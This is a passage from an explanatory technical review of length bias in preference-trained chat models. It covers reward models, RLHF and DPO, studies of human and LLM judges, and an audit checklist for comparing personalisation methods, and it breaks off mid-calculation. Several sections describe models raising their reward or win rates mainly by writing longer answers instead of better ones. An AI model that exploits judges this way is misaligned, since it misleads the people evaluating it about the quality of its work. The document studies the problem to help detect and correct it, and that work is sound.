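# Length bias in preference-trained chat models and how it distorts comparisons of personalisation methods

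## Preference training, personalisation and the problem of length

Length bias is a judge's tendency to favour longer answers more than their content merits. The judge may be a person or a language model choosing between two chatbot answers, or a reward model trained to predict such choices. Developers use these choices both to train chat models and to compare them, so a bias in the choices affects both the model and the test.

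The bias is a particular problem in research on personalisation, which means fitting a chatbot's answers to the person using it. A developer can personalise a chat model by giving it a written description of the user or by training it further on the user's choices. Training on choices tends to make answers longer. When researchers ask people which of two chatbots personalised in these ways they prefer, the results may partly reflect a difference in length.

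### Learning from choices

The raw material of preference training is the preference pair: two answers to one prompt, with a record of which one the judge chose. To learn from such pairs, a developer needs an assumption about how choices come about. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 and which also serves to rank chess players and sports teams. It gives every answer a score and makes the chance of winning depend on the scores alone:

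$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two answers, and the left-hand side is the probability that a judge prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$. The score of an answer $y$ to the prompt $x$ is $r(x,y)$, $e$ is the base of natural logarithms, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The probability depends only on the gap between the scores. Answers with equal scores each win half the time, and an answer that scores one point more than the other wins about 73% of the time, whether the scores are 1 and 0 or 11 and 10.

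Nobody observes these scores, so developers estimate them with a reward model, a model trained on preference pairs to give an answer a score that predicts human choice. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, describes a common construction: take a language model, remove the last layer, which turns its internal state into words, and train the rest to output a single number for a prompt and a response. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, as

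$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of preference pairs, $y_w$ is the chosen answer in a pair and $y_l$ the rejected one, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all pairs, and $r_\phi$ is the reward model's score, with $\phi$ standing for its adjustable parameters. The loss is low when chosen answers score well above rejected ones. A preference pair contains no reason for the choice, though. If judges often picked an answer for its length, a reward model that scores longer answers higher will predict their choices better, and the loss will fall.

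Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then uses the reward model to train the chat model. The developer starts from a model that has already learned to answer by imitating good examples, lets it write answers, scores them, and adjusts it so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

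The average is now over prompts from the data and answers that the model writes. $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with parameters $\theta$, gives the answer $y$ to the prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the same probability under the starting model. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how much the two sets of probabilities differ and is zero when they are identical. The positive number $\beta$ sets how strongly the model is penalised for moving away from the starting model.

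The penalty on drift is needed because, as Rafailov and colleagues explain, the reward model is accurate only for answers like those in its training data, and without a penalty the chat model may end up giving a few high-scoring answers over and over. However, the penalty covers every kind of drift, and nothing in the formula prevents most of the permitted drift from being towards longer answers.

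Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, trains the chat model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Their derivation starts from a known result. For any score $r$, the model that does best on the RLHF objective gives each answer the probability

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{\beta}\,r(x,y)\Big)$$

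where $\pi^*$ is that best model and $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities for prompt $x$ add up to one. Finding $Z(x)$ means summing over every possible answer, which is too expensive in practice. But one can rearrange the equation to express the score through the model:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The Bradley–Terry model needs only the gap between two scores, and $Z(x)$ is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels. Putting the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of $\pi^*$ leaves each answer with an implied score, $s_\theta$:

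$$s_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The fraction compares how likely the answer is under the model in training with how likely it was under the starting model. The DPO loss is the reward model's loss with this implied score in place of $r_\phi$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_w) - s_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

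The other symbols keep their earlier meanings. Training makes chosen answers more likely relative to rejected ones, and it adjusts most on pairs that the current scores put in the wrong order. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that including the starting model in the formula implicitly limits drift from it, so the loss has no separate term for drift. DPO fits the same Bradley–Terry model to the same kind of data as a reward model does, so a preference for length in the data can enter its implied scores in the same way.

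### Two routes to a personal chatbot

A generic model is the off-the-shelf chat model, used without user information or further preference training. Its developer has normally given it some preference training already, but for users in general.

Prompted personalisation leaves the model unchanged and gives it a written description of the user. The description can be as brief as an age, a gender and an employment status, or another language model can write a fuller one from the user's stated wishes and past conversations. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), an experiment in which 530 people judged chatbots, tested both kinds. Some systems instead look up records about the user when a question arrives, and the review *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) counts this retrieval as a separate family of methods. The records still typically reach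 the model as extra input, without changing its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), so retrieval belongs with prompting in a comparison with training.

The other route is fine-tuning, which changes the weights of an existing model through further training. Pooled fine-tuning is preference training on all users' choices together, with no individual parameters. Personal fine-tuning also learns parameters for each user. Kirk and colleagues used a version of personal fine-tuning called P-DPO, which turns a user's identifier into a short block of learned numbers and places it in front of the prompt. Training adjusts these blocks and the model's weights together. For each preference pair, it computes the DPO loss once with the user's own block and once with a generic block, and weights the two losses by a setting between 0 and 1. The generic block is used for people whose choices were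 not in the training data.

Personal fine-tuning is harder to provide than prompting because it needs a good deal of data from each user, which is often scarce. According to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, it also risks fitting quirks in that data and takes much more computing. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026), a position paper, argues that prompting is limited too. A model can take in only so much text at once, so a long history must be summarised, which loses detail, and prompts can guide surface behaviour but don't easily change the underlying reasoning. The paper predicts that the best systems will combine the two, with prompts for the immediate context and training for stable, long-term preferences. These arguments are based on how the methods are designed, and experiments are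 needed to find out whether users prefer the trained version.

Deployed products mainly personalise through prompting. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* lists what ChatGPT can draw on to personalise a response: past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files, and connected apps such as Gmail. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a background process that goes through many conversations and writes up what matters in them, so that new chats begin with up-to-date context. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* describes Claude's memory as a list of short files that the user can read, edit or delete, with a correction in one file applying to every later conversation. Users could hardly inspect or correct a preference stored in a model's weights in this way.

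Google's Gemini 3 could take in a million tokens (words or pieces of words) at once, but a person's emails and photos often amount to many times more. *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026) describes "context packing", in which the system finds the relevant material and puts it into the model's working memory. Google's current product page, *Personal Intelligence*, similarly describes Gemini analysing the prompt alongside custom instructions, past chats and app data.

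The companies train on some user data. OpenAI may use personal accounts' chats and remembered information to improve its models if the user leaves the "Improve the model for everyone" setting on. This training is for a shared model, and none of the three companies mentions separate weights for each user when describing these features. A developer considering personal fine-tuning would therefore want to know whether it works better than the existing prompt.

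### Comparing two systems

The most direct way to compare two systems is to show people unlabelled answers from both to the same prompt and ask which they prefer. This is slow and costs money, so researchers often use an LLM judge, a language model asked to score answers or choose between them. In *A Long Way to Go*, for instance, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) had a panel of 12 automatic annotators choose between pairs of answers on 500 test items for each task. They warned that the panel might favour length, so they gave more weight to other measures.

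An ordinary LLM judge has no information about the person a personalised answer is meant for. Personalisation researchers have therefore turned to simulated users, which are language models told to converse and judge as a particular person would, usually from a written profile. Kirk and colleagues note that public research typically tests methods of learning individual preferences on simulated users rather than real ones.

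The simplest summary of judges' choices is the win rate, the share of comparisons in which they choose one system's answer over another's. A win rate of 50% is a draw. Statistical models usually work with odds instead, the probability of being chosen divided by the probability of not being chosen. A win rate of 60% means odds of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. An odds ratio is how many times larger the odds of being chosen are for one system than for another, or for an answer that is one unit longer.

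An odds ratio of 1.57 multiplies the odds of winning by 1.57, which is not the same as raising the probability by 57%. It raises a 50% chance of winning to 61%, but a 90% chance only to about 93%. If 100 extra characters multiply the odds by 1.57, then 200 multiply them by 1.57 twice, or about 2.5. These effects add when expressed as changes in the logarithm of the odds (log-odds). In the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds that one answer beats another equal the difference between their scores, so an answer's length can be included in its score as one more term.

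### How equals come to look unequal

Suppose that systems A and B are equally good, so that a judge who cared only about content would choose each of them half the time. A writes 100 characters more than B, about one extra sentence. Suppose too that judges' log-odds of choosing an answer rise by 0.45 for every 100 characters. Content contributes nothing to the gap in scores and length contributes 0.45, which gives

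$$P(\text{A wins}) = \sigma(0 + 0.45) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-0.45}} \approx 0.61$$

A wins about 61% of comparisons against a system that is just as good. With 200 extra characters it would win 71%.

The slope of 0.45 comes from real judgements. Kirk and colleagues found that each additional 100 characters in a chatbot's first answer was associated with 1.57 times the odds of being chosen, and the natural logarithm of 1.57 is 0.45. Some of that association may reflect better answers, because a longer answer can be more informative, as Singhal and colleagues grant. The toy case rules out this possibility by assumption, which an actual experiment cannot do.

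A bias of this size can also reverse a ranking. Suppose B is better than A by enough to add 0.2 to its log-odds of winning (a 55% win rate at equal length). If A's responses are still 100 characters longer, B ends up 0.25 behind in log-odds and wins only 44% of the time. Collecting more judgements makes the wrong conclusion look firmer, because it narrows the confidence interval without removing the bias. If the systems were equally good, the 95% confidence interval around A's 61% win rate after 1,000 independent comparisons would run from roughly 58% to 64%, well above the 50% expected for a draw.

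The error depends mainly on the difference in length between the two systems' answers, and much less on how long both are. Two models with similar preference training will often write answers of similar length, so most of the bias cancels. This is much less likely when one system has had extra preference training and the other has only been given a prompt, because the training being tested is one cause of the difference in length. The same preference for longer answers can then affect the result twice, first through the choices used to train one system and again when judges compare the two. Hiding the systems' names and shuffling their order doesn't reduce this bias, because judges can still see how long each answer is.

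A developer who took such a result at face value might pay for training on every user's choices when a line in the prompt asking for fuller answers would have won over many of the same judges. The length gap in the toy case is realistic. In PRISM-X, first answers averaged 262 characters for the prompted chatbots and 355 for the fine-tuned models.

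## Measuring how much people and automatic judges reward length

A developer can check for length bias before training on a set of preference pairs, or before asking a judge to compare two systems. The simplest check is to guess that the judge chose the longer answer in each pair and count how often the guess is right. If length has no connection with the choices, the guess will be right about half the time.

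### The pick-the-longer test

Singhal and colleagues ran this test on three datasets in 2023. The guess was right for 55.7% of pairs in WebGPT, 59.6% in Stack and 63.1% in RLCD. Only WebGPT contains the choices of human annotators, who compared long answers to open questions. In Stack, which draws on the StackExchange technical forums, the "chosen" answer is the one with more upvotes. RLCD has no human judges. Its makers prompted a language model to write a good and a bad answer to the same request, for example by adding "generate unhelpful outputs" to the prompt. A model given that instruction may well write less, so the 63.1% could reflect how the pairs were produced rather than a preference for length.

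Newer figures are similar. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) reports 2025 figures of about 57% for both Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between two models' answers, and PRISM, the earlier collection of preferences that PRISM-X builds on. An LLM annotator produced these figures by applying a principle that favours the longer answer. In this kind of annotation, described in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026), the language model reads a principle and votes for answer A, answer B or "not applicable" on each pair. Researchers can then compare the votes with the human choices, and can test length in the same way as, say, politeness. But a simple program counts characters more reliably than a language model does, and "not applicable" votes may remove some pairs from the count, so the 2025 figures are not strictly comparable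 with those from 2023.

A result a few points above 50% may be due to chance if it comes from a small number of pairs. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) lists 33,000 preferences in one release of Chatbot Arena data and 8,011 in PRISM. With 8,011 independent pairs, the 95% confidence interval around a result of 57% extends about one percentage point either way. With 100 pairs, it extends about ten points and so includes 50%.

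Human choices are hard to predict by any method. The reward model that Singhal and colleagues trained on WebGPT picked the chosen answer only 61.5% of the time. A rule that uses only length scores in the high fifties, about half of the way from chance to the trained model's accuracy.

### Why a preference for longer answers may not be bias

The pick-the-longer test measures the association between length and a judge's choices, which doesn't by itself show how biased the judge is. If the longer answer is better in 57% of pairs, a perfectly fair judge will choose it 57% of the time. A biased judge can choose the longer answer exactly 50% of the time if longer answers tend to be worse and the bias towards length makes up the difference.

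Lamparth and colleagues formalise the distinction by calling a feature of an answer spurious if true quality does not vary with it among answers to the same prompt that match on every other measured feature. Preference data alone cannot fully establish which features are spurious, because the data contain choices but no separate measure of quality.

Length also correlates with other qualities that a judge might care about. Lamparth and colleagues studied 14,375 answers from eight models to posts on r/AITA, a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. They used only posts where other users had found the poster to be at fault. Answers that sided with the poster anyway were 124.5 characters shorter on average (95% confidence interval 108.9 to 140.0), after adjustment for the model and the prompt. A judge who dislikes flattery would therefore tend to choose longer answers here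 without caring about length. However, the link was small and not statistically reliable for yes-or-no verdicts that the researchers asked the models for separately.

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, tried to pull apart the reasons why an LLM judge chooses long answers. They split the quality of an answer, as a judge perceives it, into two parts:

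$$Q_e(z\mid x) \propto D_e(z\mid x) + H_e(z\mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $z$ the answer, $e$ the judge and $Q_e$ the perceived quality. $D_e$ is desirability, the probability that the judge will accept the answer. It depends on factors such as consistency and toxicity and, by definition, not on length. $H_e$ is information mass, the amount of information in the answer, which grows with length. Hu and colleagues measure it by conditional entropy, which reflects how much the answer adds once the prompt is known. They assume that the two parts add up to perceived quality. Their experiments test whether each part affects the win rate, but not this assumption.

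In the experiments, GPT-4 wrote ordinary and altered answers to the 805 instructions of AlpacaEval, a common test set for chat models, and then judged between them. To vary desirability, the researchers asked for answers that were biased, contradictory, illogical, toxic or full of broad and unrelated detail, while keeping information mass roughly constant. All of these won well under half of their comparisons with ordinary answers. Answers requested to be relevant or logical won more than half. Another altered version was the ordinary answer pasted three times, which tripled its length without adding information, and it lost more often than it won.

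Hu and colleagues varied information mass by asking for concise or detailed answers, without setting any conditions on desirability. Detailed answers did better than ordinary ones, which did better than concise ones. They also found that information mass rose with word count across GPT-4's answers.

GPT-4 rewarded fuller answers rather than length itself, since answers lengthened by repetition or padding lost. Up to a point, a good judge should prefer fuller answers, but the experiments cannot show where that point lies, because conditional entropy doesn't distinguish useful information from needless information. The results are also harder to interpret because a request for detail may change an answer's tone and organisation, and because the same model wrote and judged the answers. This preference matters when comparing chatbots because a model can gain from it without any training. A short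 prompt asking for richly detailed, relevant and logical answers raised GPT-4's win rate against its own ordinary answers from 50% to 70%.

Singhal and colleagues had earlier varied the length of answers without changing the instructions. They had a model write eight answers to each question, kept the longest, and had a panel of automatic annotators compare it with an ordinary answer from the same model. The longest answers won 57% of the time on Stack, but only 52% on RLCD, where they were about twice as long as usual, and 48% on WebGPT. Only the Stack result differed reliably from 50%. This is fairly weak evidence of length bias in LLM judges, at least for the judges and answers of 2023.

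### Reversing the lengths

The most informative way to test a judge is to change the length of an answer and see whether the judge's choice changes. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this with practising lawyers in *JUDGMENTBENCH*. They had Claude Opus 4.6 answer 30 realistic legal tasks, such as revising a contract clause in a client's favour. The instructions asked for excellent, good or intermediate work on six dimensions, including precision, completeness and nuance. In the main study, 51 lawyers made 1,530 choices between pairs of answers and chose the one written to the higher standard 66.9% of the time.

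That answer was also the longer one in 99.3% of the pairs. Excellent answers were typically about twice as long as intermediate ones. The lawyers' choices might therefore reflect quality, length or both. Adjusting the original results could not reliably separate the two, because the better answer was shorter in almost none of the pairs.

Yang and colleagues therefore created such pairs. They kept each excellent answer and had the model write a new version of the weaker one, reversing the difference in length. If the excellent answer had 1,000 words and the weaker one 700, the target was 1,300. They accepted a new version if it was within 5% of the target length and longer than the excellent answer. Twelve of the original lawyers then made a total of 300 judgements on pairs they had judged before, with the new long answer replacing the old short one and the order randomised.

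| Excellent answer compared with | Judgements | Excellent answer chosen when longer | Excellent answer chosen when shorter | Drop in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate | 180 | 74.4% | 42.8% | 31.7 (14.6 to 46.9) |
| Good | 120 | 64.2% | 45.0% | 19.2 (4.3 to 33.8) |
| Both | 300 | 70.3% | 43.7% | 26.7 (11.3 to 41.1) |

Once the lengths changed places, the lawyers preferred the answer written to the lower standard more often than not. To estimate how much of the original advantage went with length, Yang and colleagues used a simple model:

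$$p_{\text{before}} = 0.5 + Q + L, \qquad p_{\text{after}} = 0.5 + Q - L$$

The two $p$ values are the shares of choices for the excellent answer before and after the reversal. $L$ is the part of its advantage associated with length, and $Q$ is the rest. Assuming that being longer helps the excellent answer exactly as much as being shorter hurts it, and that nothing else changes, $L$ is 13.3 percentage points and $Q$ is 7.0. About 66% of the original advantage was therefore associated with length, and at equal length the excellent answer would win an estimated 57% of the time. The confidence interval for the length share is wide, from about 44% to 94%.

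The researchers warn that even this is not a clean estimate of bias, because longer answers may contain more useful analysis and rewriting an answer to reach a word target may change its quality. A model with 1,300 words to fill instead of 700 may cover points it had left out, which would make the length effect look too large, or it may pad, which would make the effect look too small. The follow-up also included only altered pairs, so it can't show how often the lawyers would have changed their minds on seeing the same two answers again.

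The size of the length gap made no reliable difference to how often the lawyers originally chose the better answer. They chose it 64.0% of the time in the quarter of pairs with the smallest gaps (up to 337 words) and 65.7% in the quarter with the largest (over 960 words), with somewhat higher rates in between. Yang and colleagues suggest that judges may respond more to which answer is longer than to how much longer it is. The PRISM-X estimate assumes that every extra 100 characters multiplies the odds by the same amount. That may be reasonable for chat replies of a few hundred characters, but the lawyers' choices give reason to check it.

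### Clinicians and medical LLM judges

Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026), in *Preferred, Not Safer*, analysed 26,804 blinded choices that over 700 clinicians made between answers from 13 models. The chosen answers were systematically longer than the rejected ones, which the researchers describe as a verbosity bias. Yet the clinicians rated about 50% of long answers as having a clinically meaningful problem with accuracy, compared with 24% of short answers.

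Difficult cases may produce both longer answers and more mistakes, and the models did not all answer the same cases, so these results do not show that clinicians reward length at the expense of accuracy. Within each pair, clinicians gave the answer they chose a lower accuracy score than the one they rejected in only 2.1% of comparisons. The two scores were equal in about another 37%, where length and presentation could have influenced the choice.

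Elhassan and colleagues also tested how well different features predict the choice, using 5,168 comparisons with complete ratings. They measured the fit with a pseudo-R², which is 0 for a model that predicts no better than chance and approaches 1 for perfect prediction. The safety features (accuracy and harmlessness) reached 0.551, the surface features (length, clarity and completeness) reached 0.588, and all the features combined reached 0.731. The researchers summarise this as a 51.6% share for surface features and 48.3% for safety. The surface share doesn't show how much length contributes alone, because it also includes clarity and completeness, which are merits in an answer. The two groups also overlap heavily, since adding the surface features to the safety ratings raises the fit by only 0.18.

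*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) measured how much LLM judges favour longer answers. Eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 620 clinical questions from practising US physicians. Each model then scored and ranked all eight answers to every question without seeing which model had written them. The researchers compared the same judge's ratings of answers to the same question, and controlled for which model wrote each answer and its position in the list. An answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher on average (95% confidence interval 1.20 to 1.43) and scored 0.59 points higher on a scale from 0 to 5. In simulated consultations, the difference in rank was 1.66 places when judges saw two turns of the conversation and 3.00 places when they saw six.

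These effects are large among the eight listed, but they are still associations. The scoring criteria included completeness and verifiability, both of which can require longer answers. Physicians had not finished reviewing the answers, so there was no expert ranking to check the judges against.

Ansari and colleagues also describe an experiment by Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues (2026) that comes closer to isolating bias. The experimenters paired long answers with unrelated medical questions, and some LLM judges still gave the answers high scores. An answer to a different question has little merit however much information it contains, so these scores are hard to explain except by a preference for length or style. Evidently not every judge rejects padding as GPT-4 did in the experiments of Hu and colleagues.

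### People compared with LLM judges

People and LLM judges both tend to choose longer answers, but these studies do not settle which of them is more biased, because they use different answers and measure the effect in different units, such as win rates for the lawyers and places in a ranking for the medical judges. Hu and colleagues show one case in which GPT-4 preferred a long discussion of whether a tweet was offensive while people preferred a shorter one, but one case does not show how common this is.

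A proper comparison would give human and LLM judges the same pairs of answers and then change the lengths. Yang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 judge the same legal tasks as the lawyers, and it too favoured the answers written to a higher standard, nearly all of which were longer. But the two did not agree closely. Within each task, the correlation between the lawyers' ordering of the three quality levels and GPT-5.4's averaged 0.375, where 1 would mean the same order every time. For the smaller GPT-5.4-mini it was 0.611. The length reversal tested only the lawyers, so it doesn't show how much GPT-5.4's choices would have changed. Developers therefore have no general correction factor for converting an LLM judge's length preference into a human one.

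How strongly people favour longer responses also varies a good deal between datasets. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) examined HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of about 169,000 preference pairs on helpfulness and harmlessness. Chosen responses averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940, a difference of about three words, and in most pairs the gap was close to zero. Adding length as an input to a reward model raised its accuracy from 72% to 75%, while a toxicity score raised it to 78%.

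On this evidence, length bias in HH-RLHF is modest at most, but averages can hide opposite tendencies. If judges preferred long answers to everyday questions and short answers to dangerous ones, the two preferences could cancel out in the average and still affect a model trained on the data.

### A short audit

Anyone with a set of preference pairs can do the first two steps below in an afternoon. The third needs extra ratings, and the others need a judge available to make new choices.

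1. Run the pick-the-longer test with an exact character count. Calculate the confidence interval by resampling users instead of single pairs, because one person's choices tend to resemble each other. A result near 50% means that the data contain little overall preference for length, but it is worth repeating the test for each type of prompt. A result such as 57% means that a model can fit the data better by favouring length, whether or not the judges were biased.

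2. Group the pairs by the size of the length gap and repeat the test in each group. If the longer answer wins more often as the gap grows, an odds ratio per 100 characters is a sensible summary. If the win rate is flat, as it was for the lawyers, making two systems' answers more similar in length may change little until the gap has almost closed.

3. Ask people who did not make the choices to rate the answers for accuracy and completeness, then look at pairs with equal ratings. If judges still clearly favour the longer answer, bias is a likely explanation, although tone or formatting could also be responsible. If the preference disappears, length was probably standing in for content.

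4. Give the judge some pairs in which the longer answer is plainly worse. Examples are an answer pasted three times against the original, or a long answer to some other question against a short, relevant one. A judge who often picks the long answer here is unsuitable for comparing systems that differ in length. Passing this test rules out only the crudest bias.

5. Reverse the lengths in a sample of ordinary pairs, as Yang and colleagues did. Include some unchanged pairs to see how often choices shift anyway, and have someone check whether the rewriting added or removed substance. If the choices follow length while the substance stays the same, the judge's win rates will flatter whichever system writes more.

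6. If an LLM judge is to stand in for users, give the same reversed pairs to a group of those users. Should the LLM judge's choices move further than theirs, it will overstate how much users prefer the system with longer answers. Should they move less, it will understate that preference, even if it is the fairer judge of content.

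## Why preference training makes answers longer

Preference data usually favour longer answers only slightly, yet a model trained on them may write much longer ones. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Ermon and colleagues, 2024) compared the length of answers in preference data with the length of those written by a small model trained with DPO. In HH-RLHF, chosen answers averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7. In a collection of summaries of Reddit posts, the averages were 37.9 and 35.2. After training, the model's answers were about twice as long as those in the data.

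### From a slight preference to a strong habit

Preference training makes answers longer partly because it makes high-scoring answers more likely, rather than matching how often judges chose each kind of answer. A slight but consistent difference in scores can therefore change the model's behaviour a great deal.

Take the earlier toy case, in which judges chose the longer of two equally good answers 61% of the time, and suppose that a reward model has learned the same preference, so that the longer answer scores 0.45 higher. The formula for the model that does best on the RLHF objective gives the odds that it writes the long answer rather than the short one:

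$$\frac{\pi^*(y_{\text{long}}\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_{\text{short}}\mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{\text{long}}\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{\text{short}}\mid x)}\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y_{\text{long}})-r(x,y_{\text{short}})}{\beta}\Big)$$

If $\beta$ is 0.1, a value Park and colleagues used, the last factor is $e^{4.5}$, or about 90. A model that was equally likely to write either answer before training would write the longer one 99% of the time afterwards. With $\beta$ at 1, it would write the longer one 61% of the time, as often as the judges chose it. A smaller $\beta$ exaggerates the preference more, and Park and colleagues found that models trained with smaller values wrote longer answers.

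Real training may stop well short of this optimum, but experiments show the same exaggeration. In *BA-DPO*, Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) added a signature to every answer in a preference dataset and simulated 60 annotators who tended to favour women's names. If two answers were otherwise equal, an annotator with the average bias would choose the one signed with a woman's name about 73% of the time. The model signed with a woman's name 50% of the time before DPO and 96% of the time afterwards. A signature adds nothing to an answer's quality, so the change came from the bias alone.

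Ferrara and colleagues also prove that a model without information about who made each choice, as in pooled fine-tuning, can learn only the part of a bias that annotators share. A personally fine-tuned model has that information, so in principle it can also learn that one person likes longer answers than another does. Its average answer length could therefore hide large differences between users.

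### How much of the improvement is length

Singhal and colleagues measured how much of the rise in reward during RLHF came from longer answers. They trained chat models with 7 billion parameters on WebGPT, Stack and RLCD, the three datasets from their pick-the-longer test, with a separate reward model for each. They then sorted the answers from before and after training into bins 20 tokens wide and compared average rewards within each bin. The gain at equal length is

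$$G = \frac{1}{N}\sum_b n_b\big(\bar r_b^{\,\text{after}} - \bar r_b^{\,\text{before}}\big)$$

where $b$ is a bin, $n_b$ is the number of answers in it from both models together, $N$ is the total over all bins, and the two $\bar r_b$ are the bin's average rewards after and before training. Dividing $G$ by the overall rise in reward gives the share of the improvement that is unrelated to length.

| Dataset | Average tokens before training | Average tokens after | Overall rise in reward | Rise at equal length | Share unrelated to length |
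|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 | 230 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 2% |
| RLCD | 59 | 94 | 0.94 | 0.25 | 27% |
| Stack | 203 | 257 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 53% |

On WebGPT, the reward rose almost entirely because more answers fell into the longer bins, where scores were already higher. The 2% share unrelated to length is uncertain, because few bins contained answers from both before and after training. Singhal and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with a penalty on drift three times as strong. WebGPT answers then grew only to 120 tokens, and the share unrelated to length was 15%, still low. Answers on Stack were already close to the length limit before training and had little room to grow, which may explain part of that dataset's higher share.

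In another experiment they dropped the learned reward and trained on length alone. The reward was

$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\mathrm{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

where $\mathrm{len}(y)$ is the answer's length in tokens and $L$ is a target, set at 156 for WebGPT, 120 for RLCD and 250 for Stack. An answer of exactly the target length earns the maximum of 1. The panel of automatic annotators preferred the resulting model to the starting model in 56% of comparisons on WebGPT, against 58% for the model trained on the learned reward. The figures were 64% against 63% on RLCD and 59% against 58% on Stack.

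The WebGPT results don't support the conclusion that the learned rewards taught the models only length, or that the panel rewarded only length. The model trained on length wrote just 118 tokens on average, yet it did better than the longest-of-eight answers from the earlier test, which averaged 141 tokens and did not reliably beat ordinary ones. Training on length had evidently changed something else about the answers. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty on drift discouraged repetitive text, so the model could lengthen its answers only by making them more descriptive. When they removed the penalty, WebGPT answers grew to 167 tokens but won only 53% of comparisons. Still, the experiment shows that a respectable win rate doesn't prove a reward model has learned much about what people want.

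### Why reward models learn length first

The reward model trained on WebGPT relied on length far more than the slight skew towards longer answers in its data would suggest. Among eight answers to the same prompt, the correlation between length and reward averaged 0.72. To find out why, Singhal and colleagues tracked the model's confidence on each preference pair over several passes through the training data. They measured confidence as the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's score.

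The reward model's confidence stayed near zero for most pairs, so it had learned little from them. It came to predict a few easy pairs correctly and with high confidence, and in most of these the chosen answer was the longer one. The great majority of its confident mistakes were on pairs in which the shorter answer had won. The reward model learns to favour length because this works on the easy pairs, then applies the same pattern to all the others. Selecting pairs so that longer and shorter answers win equally often doesn't always fix this. On RLCD, it reduced the correlation with length only from 0.67 to 0.62.

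Preferences do not always favour longer answers. Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model on judgements of harmlessness, where short refusals often do well. Its scores had a correlation of about −0.3 with length, and training a chat model with it did not lengthen the answers.

Some newer reward models favour concise answers in mathematics. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models on school-level problems, pairing a correct solution with an incorrect one and making one much wordier. DeBERTa, an older model, picked the correct solution 84% of the time when it was the wordy one and 50% of the time when it was the concise one. The other four did better when the correct solution was concise. Skywork-Qwen-8B, for example, scored 85% on concise correct solutions and 71% on wordy ones. A developer therefore can't assume that a current reward model has the bias that Singhal and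 colleagues found in 2023, especially on a different kind of task.

### DPO and the sum over tokens

DPO also tends to lengthen answers. Singhal and colleagues found that it raised the average answer length from 100 to 164 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 248 on Stack and from 59 to 68 on RLCD. In all three cases, answers grew less than with RLHF.

Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, argue that the formula itself contributes to this, in addition to any skew in the data. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the logarithm in DPO's implied score is a sum:

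$$s_\theta(x,y) = \beta \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens in the answer, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ is the sequence of tokens before it. Each token adds a term, so a longer answer can have a larger score.

Take an answer of 200 tokens and another of 100, with $\beta$ at 0.1. Suppose training has made every token in both answers about 5% more likely, which adds roughly 0.05 per token to the sum. The scores are then

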